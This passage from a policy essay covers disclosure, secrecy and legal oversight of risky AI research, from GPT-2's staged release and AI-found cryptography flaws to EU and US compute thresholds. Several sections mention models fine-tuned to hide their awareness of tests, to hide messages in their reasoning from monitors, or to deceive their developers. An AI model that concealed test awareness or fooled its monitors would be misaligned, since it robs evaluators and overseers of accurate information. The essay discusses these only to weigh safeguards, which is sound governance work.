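Researchers were much more careful about accidents, and 91% of the papers described protections for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment or having a person approve its commands. These protections stop the agent from damaging the wrong computer during the trial, but they have no effect once somebody else has downloaded it.

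Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 19 (61%) came with published code or attack prompts, compared with 8 of the 23 (35%) that didn't mention it. Authors who publish code may feel more obliged to discuss what others could do with it, so the difference doesn't show that thinking about misuse makes people careless. But a conference that gives credit for thoughtful ethics statements would reward these authors for describing a risk they had increased by publishing.

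Six leading security conferences have ethics rules for 2026, and all six reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security's rules, among the strictest, require authors to analyse who could be harmed, list their countermeasures or the risks they have left in place, and explain why they decided to go ahead. Happe and Cito suspect the gap will persist, because authors can meet most of the requirements by writing more. They would prefer conferences to ask what authors did to prevent misuse. Most of their sample predates the new rules, so it is too early to tell whether they are right.

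### How steganography researchers answered

Research on hidden messages raises the same issue, and researchers responded to it very differently in two papers from 2026. One team planned to release its code for detecting hidden messages, and to coordinate disclosure of the attack code with others before making it public. This gives defenders a head start and leaves the most sensitive decision for later, when other people can have a say in it.

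The other paper answers "not applicable" to the checklist's question about safeguards, which concerns the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, because it releases neither. That answer fits the question's wording, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the paper itself explains how to do something dangerous.

The question fits an image generator or a collection of scraped photographs, because people misuse the file itself. With hidden messages, a clear description may be enough for misuse, especially now that AI agents can write the code. The Qwen paper's detailed appendices would also count as text rather than a dataset, although a reader could use them to make one.

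A better question would be what a competent reader could do after reading the paper that they couldn't do before. Authors would then have to consider the method as well as the files, and a reviewer who knew the field could check their answer against earlier publications. The question would also protect harmless work, because a team that repeated a published experiment on a small model could answer "nothing much" and cite the original without further explanation. Authors who had found something more dangerous could say what they had left out and who may request it.

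### Does reflection need a veto?

Defenders of these schemes argue that thinking about misuse is valuable even if nobody can stop the project. An engineer at Stanford described a team spending two hours coming up with bad uses for its technology because it didn't want the panel to find an obvious one first. Those two hours are worthwhile if they lead a team to a safer experiment.

Some of the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed also saw dangers in a veto. One engineer thought that a worrying outcome could make a subject more important to study, which is true of model organisms. A medical researcher pointed out that the panel would suffer no consequences if it approved something harmful, and wondered how much authority it should have. Still, 11 of the 16 interviewees would let the panel reject an especially bad proposal, and five of those 11 wanted it to try hard to reach agreement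 first.

The Stanford results do not establish that reflection works without enforcement power. The panel never used its last resort in that first year, but researchers received no money until the panel was satisfied, and everyone involved knew that. The hacking papers are closer to a test of reflection alone, and their researchers often named the danger and then published the code.

Stanford's 58% is not directly comparable with the 17% of resubmitted ICLR papers that had real changes, because it comes from asking people whether they felt influenced, whereas Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers. The two figures therefore don't show that early review works three times as well. A fairer comparison uses the four of 16 Stanford researchers (25%) who could name a concrete change, but with numbers that small, the difference from 17% could easily be due to chance.

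Timing still seems likely to matter, since nobody can redesign a finished experiment. But a late review could do more for a fine-tuning paper than for most others, because leaving out a dataset or part of a recipe is a real safeguard that takes an afternoon. Many authors, however, post a preprint before the conference has assigned a reviewer. A conference could ask them to answer the misuse questions before posting. It could not enforce this, but authors would at least see the questions while the recipe was still private.

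## Withholding results, from GPT-2 to cryptography

Authors have usually decided what to leave out of a paper before a conference asks them about it. AI developers have faced this decision since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back most of a language model called GPT-2. Some alignment groups, which try to make AI systems do what people intend, have kept whole research programmes secret. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings about the cryptography that protects the internet.

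### GPT-2 in four instalments

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent English, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, and it published the smallest first, then waited to see how people used it before publishing the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
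|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | samples of the models' output, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | a report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI's own detector |

Four research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 under a legal agreement. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect the model's output after fine-tuning. Cornell's readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's stories at 6.07 out of 10. The two larger models scored 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size raised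 credibility very little. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had spent about \$25,000 training Grover, a model of the same size that wrote fake news. They argued for releasing such models because Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector.

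Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. It took about \$50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free. Staged release had therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, although OpenAI waited nine months to release its own. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of that size in a day for \$672.

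Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy and planned to publish it in July 2019. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, Leahy decided that a habit of caution in the field mattered more than releasing this one model. (The copy also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.)

When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no sign that anyone had carried it out. This doesn't show that staged release worked, because a competent propaganda office would not have discussed its plans on a forum. The Brown copy had also been public for over two months without visible harm, which suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Critics had suspected this from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the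 danger while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work.

OpenAI soon stopped using this form of staged release. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access through an interface, where it could cut off abusers. It did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025, which it released in one step after testing. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is closer to OpenAI's original staged release, but Z.AI gave the same model to more and more people, while OpenAI gave everyone larger and larger models.

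### Secrecy by default

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on "infohazards", by which it meant information that could speed up the development of powerful AI.

Conjecture's policy classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with named groups, such as another alignment organisation. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the default was to agree. A private project could be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders consented. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders. Anyone who deliberately leaked information would lose their job, regardless of seniority.

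Conjecture justified the short lists with arithmetic. If each of $n$ people keeps a secret with probability $p$, and they act independently, all of them keep it with probability $p^n$. For 30 people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group, adopted non-disclosure by default in 2018, keeping most new results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI feared that its results might help people build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first worrying whether they would be safe to publish. Anthropic has described a more flexible approach. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal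 review for difficult cases. It doesn't seem to have published that procedure in nearly as much detail as Conjecture published its own.

Supporters of secrecy point out that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so an insight useful for both will mostly help capabilities work. They also argue that an idea already being public doesn't justify sharing it, because drawing attention to an obscure idea still spreads it. Conjecture treated even its interest in a published method for faster training as something to hide.

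Critics reply that ideas are easy to come up with and most of them are wrong. An AI developer would benefit much more from knowing which ideas work, and alignment researchers rarely know that. A researcher who is afraid to test or discuss an idea may overrate it for years, because nobody else can find the mistake. Secrecy also makes it hard for young researchers to show an employer what they have done, and for donors to judge whether a group deserves their money. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a trusted insider, and it is difficult to do that without being self-serving. Conjecture itself conceded that nearly all ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think.

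The critics' point about knowing what works is less reassuring for fine-tuning research, because a paper like the one on the test-marking Qwen model gives readers a method that someone has already tested.

MIRI reported in December 2020 that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed to meet its hopes. In 2024 it said its priority was now informing policymakers and the public. Outsiders still know little about what it tried, so another group could spend years repeating the same mistakes. Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter, but no public account of those reviews seems to exist. The policy probably wouldn't have covered most of the fine-tuning experiments that worry people, because a dataset that teaches a small model not to mention tests, for example, doesn't speed up AI development. Anthropic still seems to decide case by case, and in 2026 it handled three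 sets of cryptographic findings in three different ways.

### Two sets of findings that Anthropic published

Under coordinated disclosure, the standard procedure in software security, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. Anthropic did something similar after its researchers used the company's AI to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. They told HAWK's designers in June and described the attack in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK within a day. HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard, so no bank or website had to change anything.

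The next findings concerned lattices, the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic privately showed its results to several cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel that included those cryptographers, issued its assessment the same day.

As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the main result is a way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in roughly

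$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps, where $n$ is the size of each block in the problem and $k$ depends on the number of blocks. For a fixed $k$, this grows surprisingly slowly. If the exponent were simply $\log_2 n$, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$ steps. An attack that needed $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. But the real exponent is much larger, and the US standards keep $n$ at 256 and add blocks when they need more security. CIRG estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions.

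Nobody could use such an attack, so Anthropic lost little by publishing it. Cryptographers learned that the standards have a structural weakness that somebody might exploit better. They were also somewhat reassured by Anthropic's report that it had found no better attack on these systems using ordinary computers. CIRG asked AI companies to keep reporting what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

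### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the affected algorithms. It had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

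Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then issued a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so software companies cannot fix them with a patch. The new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

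On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it remained confident in the post-quantum standards and that organisations should move to them much faster. It didn't say which older algorithms were weak.

### How much the warning gave away

Defenders need to know what to replace, but telling them also helps attackers work out what is broken. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators to check their systems for a list of methods that included most elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption keys, but left out two larger curves and RSA, an older method. Valsorda (2026) concluded the same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The government has not confirmed this. If Valsorda is right, attackers know where to look but still have to work out how to attack the curves.

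*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) makes a good case against this amount of secrecy. The experts who had seen the findings couldn't discuss them, so everyone else relied on hints from people who might not have had inside information. Soghoian fears a rushed change of encryption that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems. The conflicting warnings also unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

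Rumours had spread before the lattice results too. According to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November. CIRG then put up a website that listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, which many people took as a sign of disaster. Knodel wishes that everyone had waited. That was reasonable advice for the lattice results, because the full papers and an independent assessment came out after two weeks. For the other findings, the public has no date for the papers or an assessment. A panel like CIRG could probably help even if it had to keep the method secret, because people outside the companies and the intelligence agencies could then say how urgent the problem is.

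The US government may go beyond restricting publication. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work, and *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the NSA had told them to. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* says the agency may also try to stop commercial AI users from looking for weaknesses.

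Anthropic and OpenAI had just endorsed the opposite view in a statement that cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The NSA could at least make a pause effective for a while, since few companies have models this capable, but it would have no such influence over people who fine-tune open models.

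### When withholding works

Withholding a result seems to work best when few people have it, somebody can fix the problem it exposes, everyone knows when the secrecy will end, and others are slow to rediscover the result. If fixing the problem takes longer than rediscovering the result, secrecy can only postpone the harm. Low-cost fine-tuning meets some of these conditions much better than others.

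A secret is easier to keep when few people know it, and a fine-tuning team is usually small. By Conjecture's arithmetic, eight people who are each 95% reliable would keep a secret with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Secrecy is also easier to maintain for a few months than for several years. But it ends once somebody uploads the dataset or the adapter, as Meta learned when LLaMA's weights leaked. OpenAI avoided that risk by withholding its dangerous versions of gpt-oss.

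HAWK's designers could respond to a flaw in their signature scheme by withdrawing it, and a bank can replace its encryption, although that takes time. But Qwen's developer cannot patch the copies of its model that people have already downloaded. It could make the next version harder to retrain, but an attacker could keep using the old one.

Anthropic and OpenAI's engineers have a date to work towards, the first half of 2027, though neither company has promised to publish its methods then. According to Soghoian, NIST plans to issue a faster timetable for retiring vulnerable algorithms. MIRI and Conjecture set no general date for publishing what they kept secret, so temporary caution can easily become permanent. A fine-tuning result has no natural deadline, because nobody will recall the old models.

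**Slow rediscovery.** Withholding a result works better when others are slow to rediscover it, and fine-tuning does worst on this condition. Even in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, though they don't say whether they found the same ones. By one estimate, each of the attacks Anthropic published in July took about a week and cost about \$100,000, more than 200 times as much as the documents and computing for the first stage of the Qwen training. If ten other groups each have a 5% chance per month of finding the same fine-tuning recipe, the chance that none of them finds it within six months is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%.

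These numbers are invented, and a recipe that depends on an unusual dataset could stay secret much longer. But a researcher who used standard methods and public data should assume that others will soon get the same result. The WHO's experts raised the same objection to redacting the bird flu papers.

### Telling evaluators first

No vendor can repair a model that has already been downloaded, but evaluators can change their tests. If a team found a cheap way to make a model hide its awareness of tests, it could privately send the result, the data and an altered model to a few evaluators before publishing. These could include the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the developers' own testing teams. An evaluator that measured test awareness by counting a model's remarks about tests would learn that the count was no longer reliable. It could then rerun important tests in more realistic settings,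 or compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Coordinated disclosure of this kind would use the delay to let evaluators try the altered model against their own methods. Three months might be long enough, and the researchers could then publish whether or not anyone had found a good solution. A fixed date matters because some evaluators work for developers, who may not want customers to hear that their safety tests are unreliable. The researchers could still release the most sensitive data only on request. One of the teams working on hidden messages in 2026 already planned something like this for its attack code.

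Evaluators may not be able to do much with the warning. Donnelly and colleagues found no reliable detector for their Qwen model, and three months' notice would probably not have been enough to develop one. It is also unclear whom to warn. A small developer that isn't on anyone's list would hear the news at the same time as the attackers. A sudden recommendation to stop trusting some kind of test could also reveal part of the secret, as the NSA's advice may have done, and in this case a reader could follow up the hint cheaply.

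The procedure makes sense only for a result that would change how evaluators work and that others are unlikely to publish first. A reliable way to hide messages in a large model's reasoning would probably qualify. The sentence-finding experiments on small Llama models would not have qualified, and delaying their publication would have achieved nothing.

CIRG's request for negative results would be easier to adopt. A team that tried and failed to train a model to hide messages could report which model it used, how long it trained and how it measured failure. Overseers could then tell which models they can still monitor by reading the models' reasoning, and the report would give an attacker little beyond a list of methods that failed.

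Somebody would still have to receive these reports and warnings. Funders could sometimes introduce researchers to a recipient, since they already know who is doing the work. The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself and funded the Qwen experiment, so it could have asked to see the results a few weeks before everyone else.

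## Where AI laws leave small fine-tuning projects

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a small team to get permission before retraining an open model. Legislators wrote these laws for companies that train or sell large models. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 is much stricter and might make it a crime to keep the retrained model on a laptop.

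### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission (2025) says the Act aims to promote innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

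Donnelly and colleagues' work on the test-marking Qwen model would fit both exemptions. The second also covers companies, so OpenAI could have trained its dangerous versions of gpt-oss in Europe without coming under the Act, as long as it didn't release them. Neither exemption depends on what researchers train the model to do.

The legal position is less clear if the project uploads the resulting model. The Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, and free downloads count too. But the supply has to be part of a commercial activity, and a university group sharing a model organism could plausibly argue that its release isn't. A start-up that posts an altered model to attract customers would find that harder to argue.

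### A third of the original training

If the exemptions do not apply, the duties of the person who altered the model depend on whether they count as its "provider". Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of another company's model becomes a provider. The Commission presumes a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original took. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't estimate it, they should use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$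 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The first training pass in the Qwen experiment took about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Against the lower of the two fallback figures,

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{22}}{1.5 \times 10^{19}} \approx 2{,}200,$$

so the pass was some 2,000 times too small. At \$3 an hour for a chip, reaching the threshold would cost about \$70,000, compared with \$30 for the pass.

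Anyone can roughly estimate Qwen's training compute, and the estimate shows that the fallback favors the regulator here. The previous generation of Qwen models was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. If this one was too, its training took around $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and a third of that is about 130,000 times the compute used in the pass.

The Commission considered a stricter threshold for modifiers in its draft guidelines, around $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Qwen pass would have fallen below that threshold too, by a factor of 200.

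Lawyers' summaries leave a little doubt about whether the threshold is the only test. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission will judge what counts as significant case by case. That might allow it to act against the developers of a cheap run that made a model much more dangerous. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. A small team that stays below that mark could reasonably rely on the FAQ.

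Even a modifier who passes the threshold has duties that cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer's fine-tuning of its own model never creates a new model, however much computing it takes, because the Commission treats it as part of the original model's life. The developer's existing duties continue to apply.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The amendments to the Act that it proposed in November 2025 mostly postpone the rules for high-risk systems and do not change the two research exemptions. The one-third figure is in guidelines, so the Commission could lower it without new legislation.

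### What computing power measures

The usual estimate of training compute does not depend on the content of the training data. By this estimate, training a model on ninety million tokens of thank-you letters takes the same amount of compute as training it on as many tokens that teach it not to mention tests.

For pretraining, compute is still a fair guide to danger, because a model with more parameters trained on more text is usually better at most things, including harmful ones. This relationship doesn't hold for fine-tuning, because the model already has most of the abilities, as gpt-oss did, and a small amount of training can bring them out, redirect them or hide them.

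The one-third rule also fails as a measure of risk, because the limit rises with the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines list eight reference models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta wont sign code of practice*. Somebody who retrains the least compute-intensive of these becomes a provider after $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while somebody who retrains a far more capable model can use a hundred times as much and stay below the limit. The rule does make sense for deciding when a model has become mostly somebody else's work, and therefore who should do the paperwork.

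The Commission's AI Office has called compute an "imperfect proxy". *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a response to the Office's consultation filed in the German parliament's lobby register, quotes the phrase and argues that testing what a model can do would be the best measure. But it accepts that compute gives developers legal certainty in the near term. A team can calculate its compute before training but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards, and for a small project the measuring may cost more than the training. Tests would also be least reliable for a model trained to recognise them.

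### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Covered developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit.

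A university group falls far below these thresholds. SB 53 comes closest to covering the abilities in question in its list of safety incidents that developers must report, normally within 15 days. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a company that built a model organism would have to report the intended result as a safety incident.

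SB 53 might apply to small teams in a way California probably did not intend. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company published the weights of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, a student who fine-tuned it could arguably have "trained" a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The student would be far below the revenue threshold, but developers below it still have some duties, such as publishing a report when they release a model.

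An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning directly. The legislature passed it in 2024, and it covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and \$100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model became responsible for the result only if they used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at a cost of more than \$10 million. Below that threshold, the fine-tuned model counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care before release to ensure that neither the model nor its derivatives would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This would have pushed developers towards something like the test that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

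Opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected that no developer can control what strangers do with a published model, so the bill would discourage open release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that it concentrated on the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The laws that followed leave the same gap for smaller models.

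| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Multiple of the Qwen pass |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft for modifiers | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 200 |
| EU fallback, ordinary model | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 2,200 |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 220,000 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning (vetoed) | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 2 million |
| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 6.7 million |

In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect evidence, keep evaluating open models and be ready to act if the risks grew. That advice is reasonable if somebody does the monitoring, but downloads and private fine-tuning leave very little to monitor. The life-sciences policy of July 2026 doesn't fill the gap because it mostly exempts computational work.

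Congress may stop states from regulating small fine-tuning projects. A bipartisan draft from two House members would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law requiring review of fine-tuning projects would probably fall under that ban. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. Blocking a company's release would do little about an adapter someone trained at home.

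### A ban on traits

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set rules. After that, companies building or selling such systems would need a charter, according to Stan's (2026) *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

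Developers would also have to submit a plan to the department before starting and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Of the AI laws and bills here, this proposal comes closest to how US agencies review risky pathogen research, because someone outside the project would read the plan while it can still change.

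The part that matters most for fine-tuning is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The list includes the capacity to:

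- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Several experiments would risk prosecution. A model trained to hide messages in ordinary text can deceive the humans who read it. The test-marking Qwen model is a borderline case, for the same reasons it was under Starace and colleagues' scheme. OpenAI deliberately tried to produce the weapons and hacking traits when it altered gpt-oss. Self-prediction isn't on the list, though a prosecutor could perhaps argue that it "could lead to" superintelligence.

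The phrase "modify its own functions" might cover almost any open model that is good at programming. Such a model can write a fine-tuning script and, if it has a command line and a copy of its own weights, run the script on that copy. Whether the model has the trait would then depend on what its user connected it to.

Because the rule also includes the word "possess", a researcher who downloaded a deceptive model to build a detector would break the same rule as someone who wanted to use it for fraud. It would be hard to continue Shenoy and colleagues' auditing project, which has hundreds of models trained to have known habits. The word "fund" would put grant-makers at risk as well as the researchers they support.

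An exemption for research could solve much of this. Neither the one-page summary that the sponsors released on 3 September, before the bill itself, nor Roll Call's account mentions one. In that summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that has the forbidden abilities "or can easily be modified" to have them. This wording is especially awkward for open models, because cheap fine-tuning means they are normally easy to modify. Their developers would have to worry about everything that a competent stranger could train into them.

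Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced closure. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who had been warned that a model might start to deceive people could therefore risk prosecution if it did, even if the researcher didn't intend it.

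### The case for the bill and against it

Sanders argues it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders acknowledge they are losing control. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar says no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He also says the bill would leave many AI systems alone. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group.

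A ban on traits also avoids the objection to compute thresholds, because it applies regardless of training cost. If a model that deceives its overseers is dangerous, it is dangerous whether it cost \$30 or \$30 million to train.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill bans systems for what they *could* do rather than for harm they have done. This is its weaker objection, because rules on pathogens work the same way, and few people would want the government to wait for an outbreak before regulating a virus. Its stronger objection draws on the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research. If so, the bill would outlaw products that people now use at work.

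The sponsors presumably have large companies in mind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Yet the ban on traits, as Reason describes it, covers any person and has no minimum size, so it could apply to a graduate student with a 1-billion-parameter model that bluffs at cards.

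Others who want more regulation also have doubts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, could accept a temporary pause but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted something more measured.

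The bill would also hinder part of its own programme. The new department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Its staff would need to know how the capabilities arise and whether removing them works, which researchers learn by training models that have them. A licence for research on small models that required the weights to stay private would suit the bill's purpose better than a ban on possession.

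The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, which Republicans control. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. That version would not cover most experiments on deception and test recognition.

### Funders, hosting sites and chip rental

Until a law covers these projects, any outside check has to come from organisations whose help the researchers need. Funders already have suitable rules in other fields. Since 2005, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, two large British funders of medical research, have asked applicants to consider possible misuse of their research. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI, and to state whether their results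 could be misused. A fine-tuning project that applied to Horizon Europe would have to answer these questions even though the AI Act exempts it.

Hosting sites can act on projects that have no grant. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open 6-billion-parameter model on several years of posts from a notoriously racist message board and had the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post on the same board. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere. Hugging Face's rules forbid malicious software, harassment and sexual content involving children, among other things. They were easier to apply to GPT-4chan than they would be to a model that recognises when it is being tested.

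Files removed from one site can also reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models and adapters, banned those made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users had saved many of the adapters beforehand. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face has a gentler tool that would suit model organisms better. Uploaders can "gate" a model so that people must log in, share their contact details and wait for the uploader to approve each request. The US biosecurity board wanted a similar system for the bird flu papers and found that none existed. Gating an altered model takes a few clicks, but it depends on the researcher choosing to use it and on approved users not passing the file on. Hugging Face could make gating the default for any model whose uploader describes it as deliberately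 deceptive, which would inconvenience honest researchers very little.

Companies that rent out chips have fewer ways to detect or stop these projects. Amazon's rules for cloud customers prohibit crime, incitement to violence and breaking into other people's systems, but training a model to recognise tests is none of these. A provider that rents out a bare machine also can't easily see what the customer is training. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but a ten-hour job on one chip would look like thousands of others.

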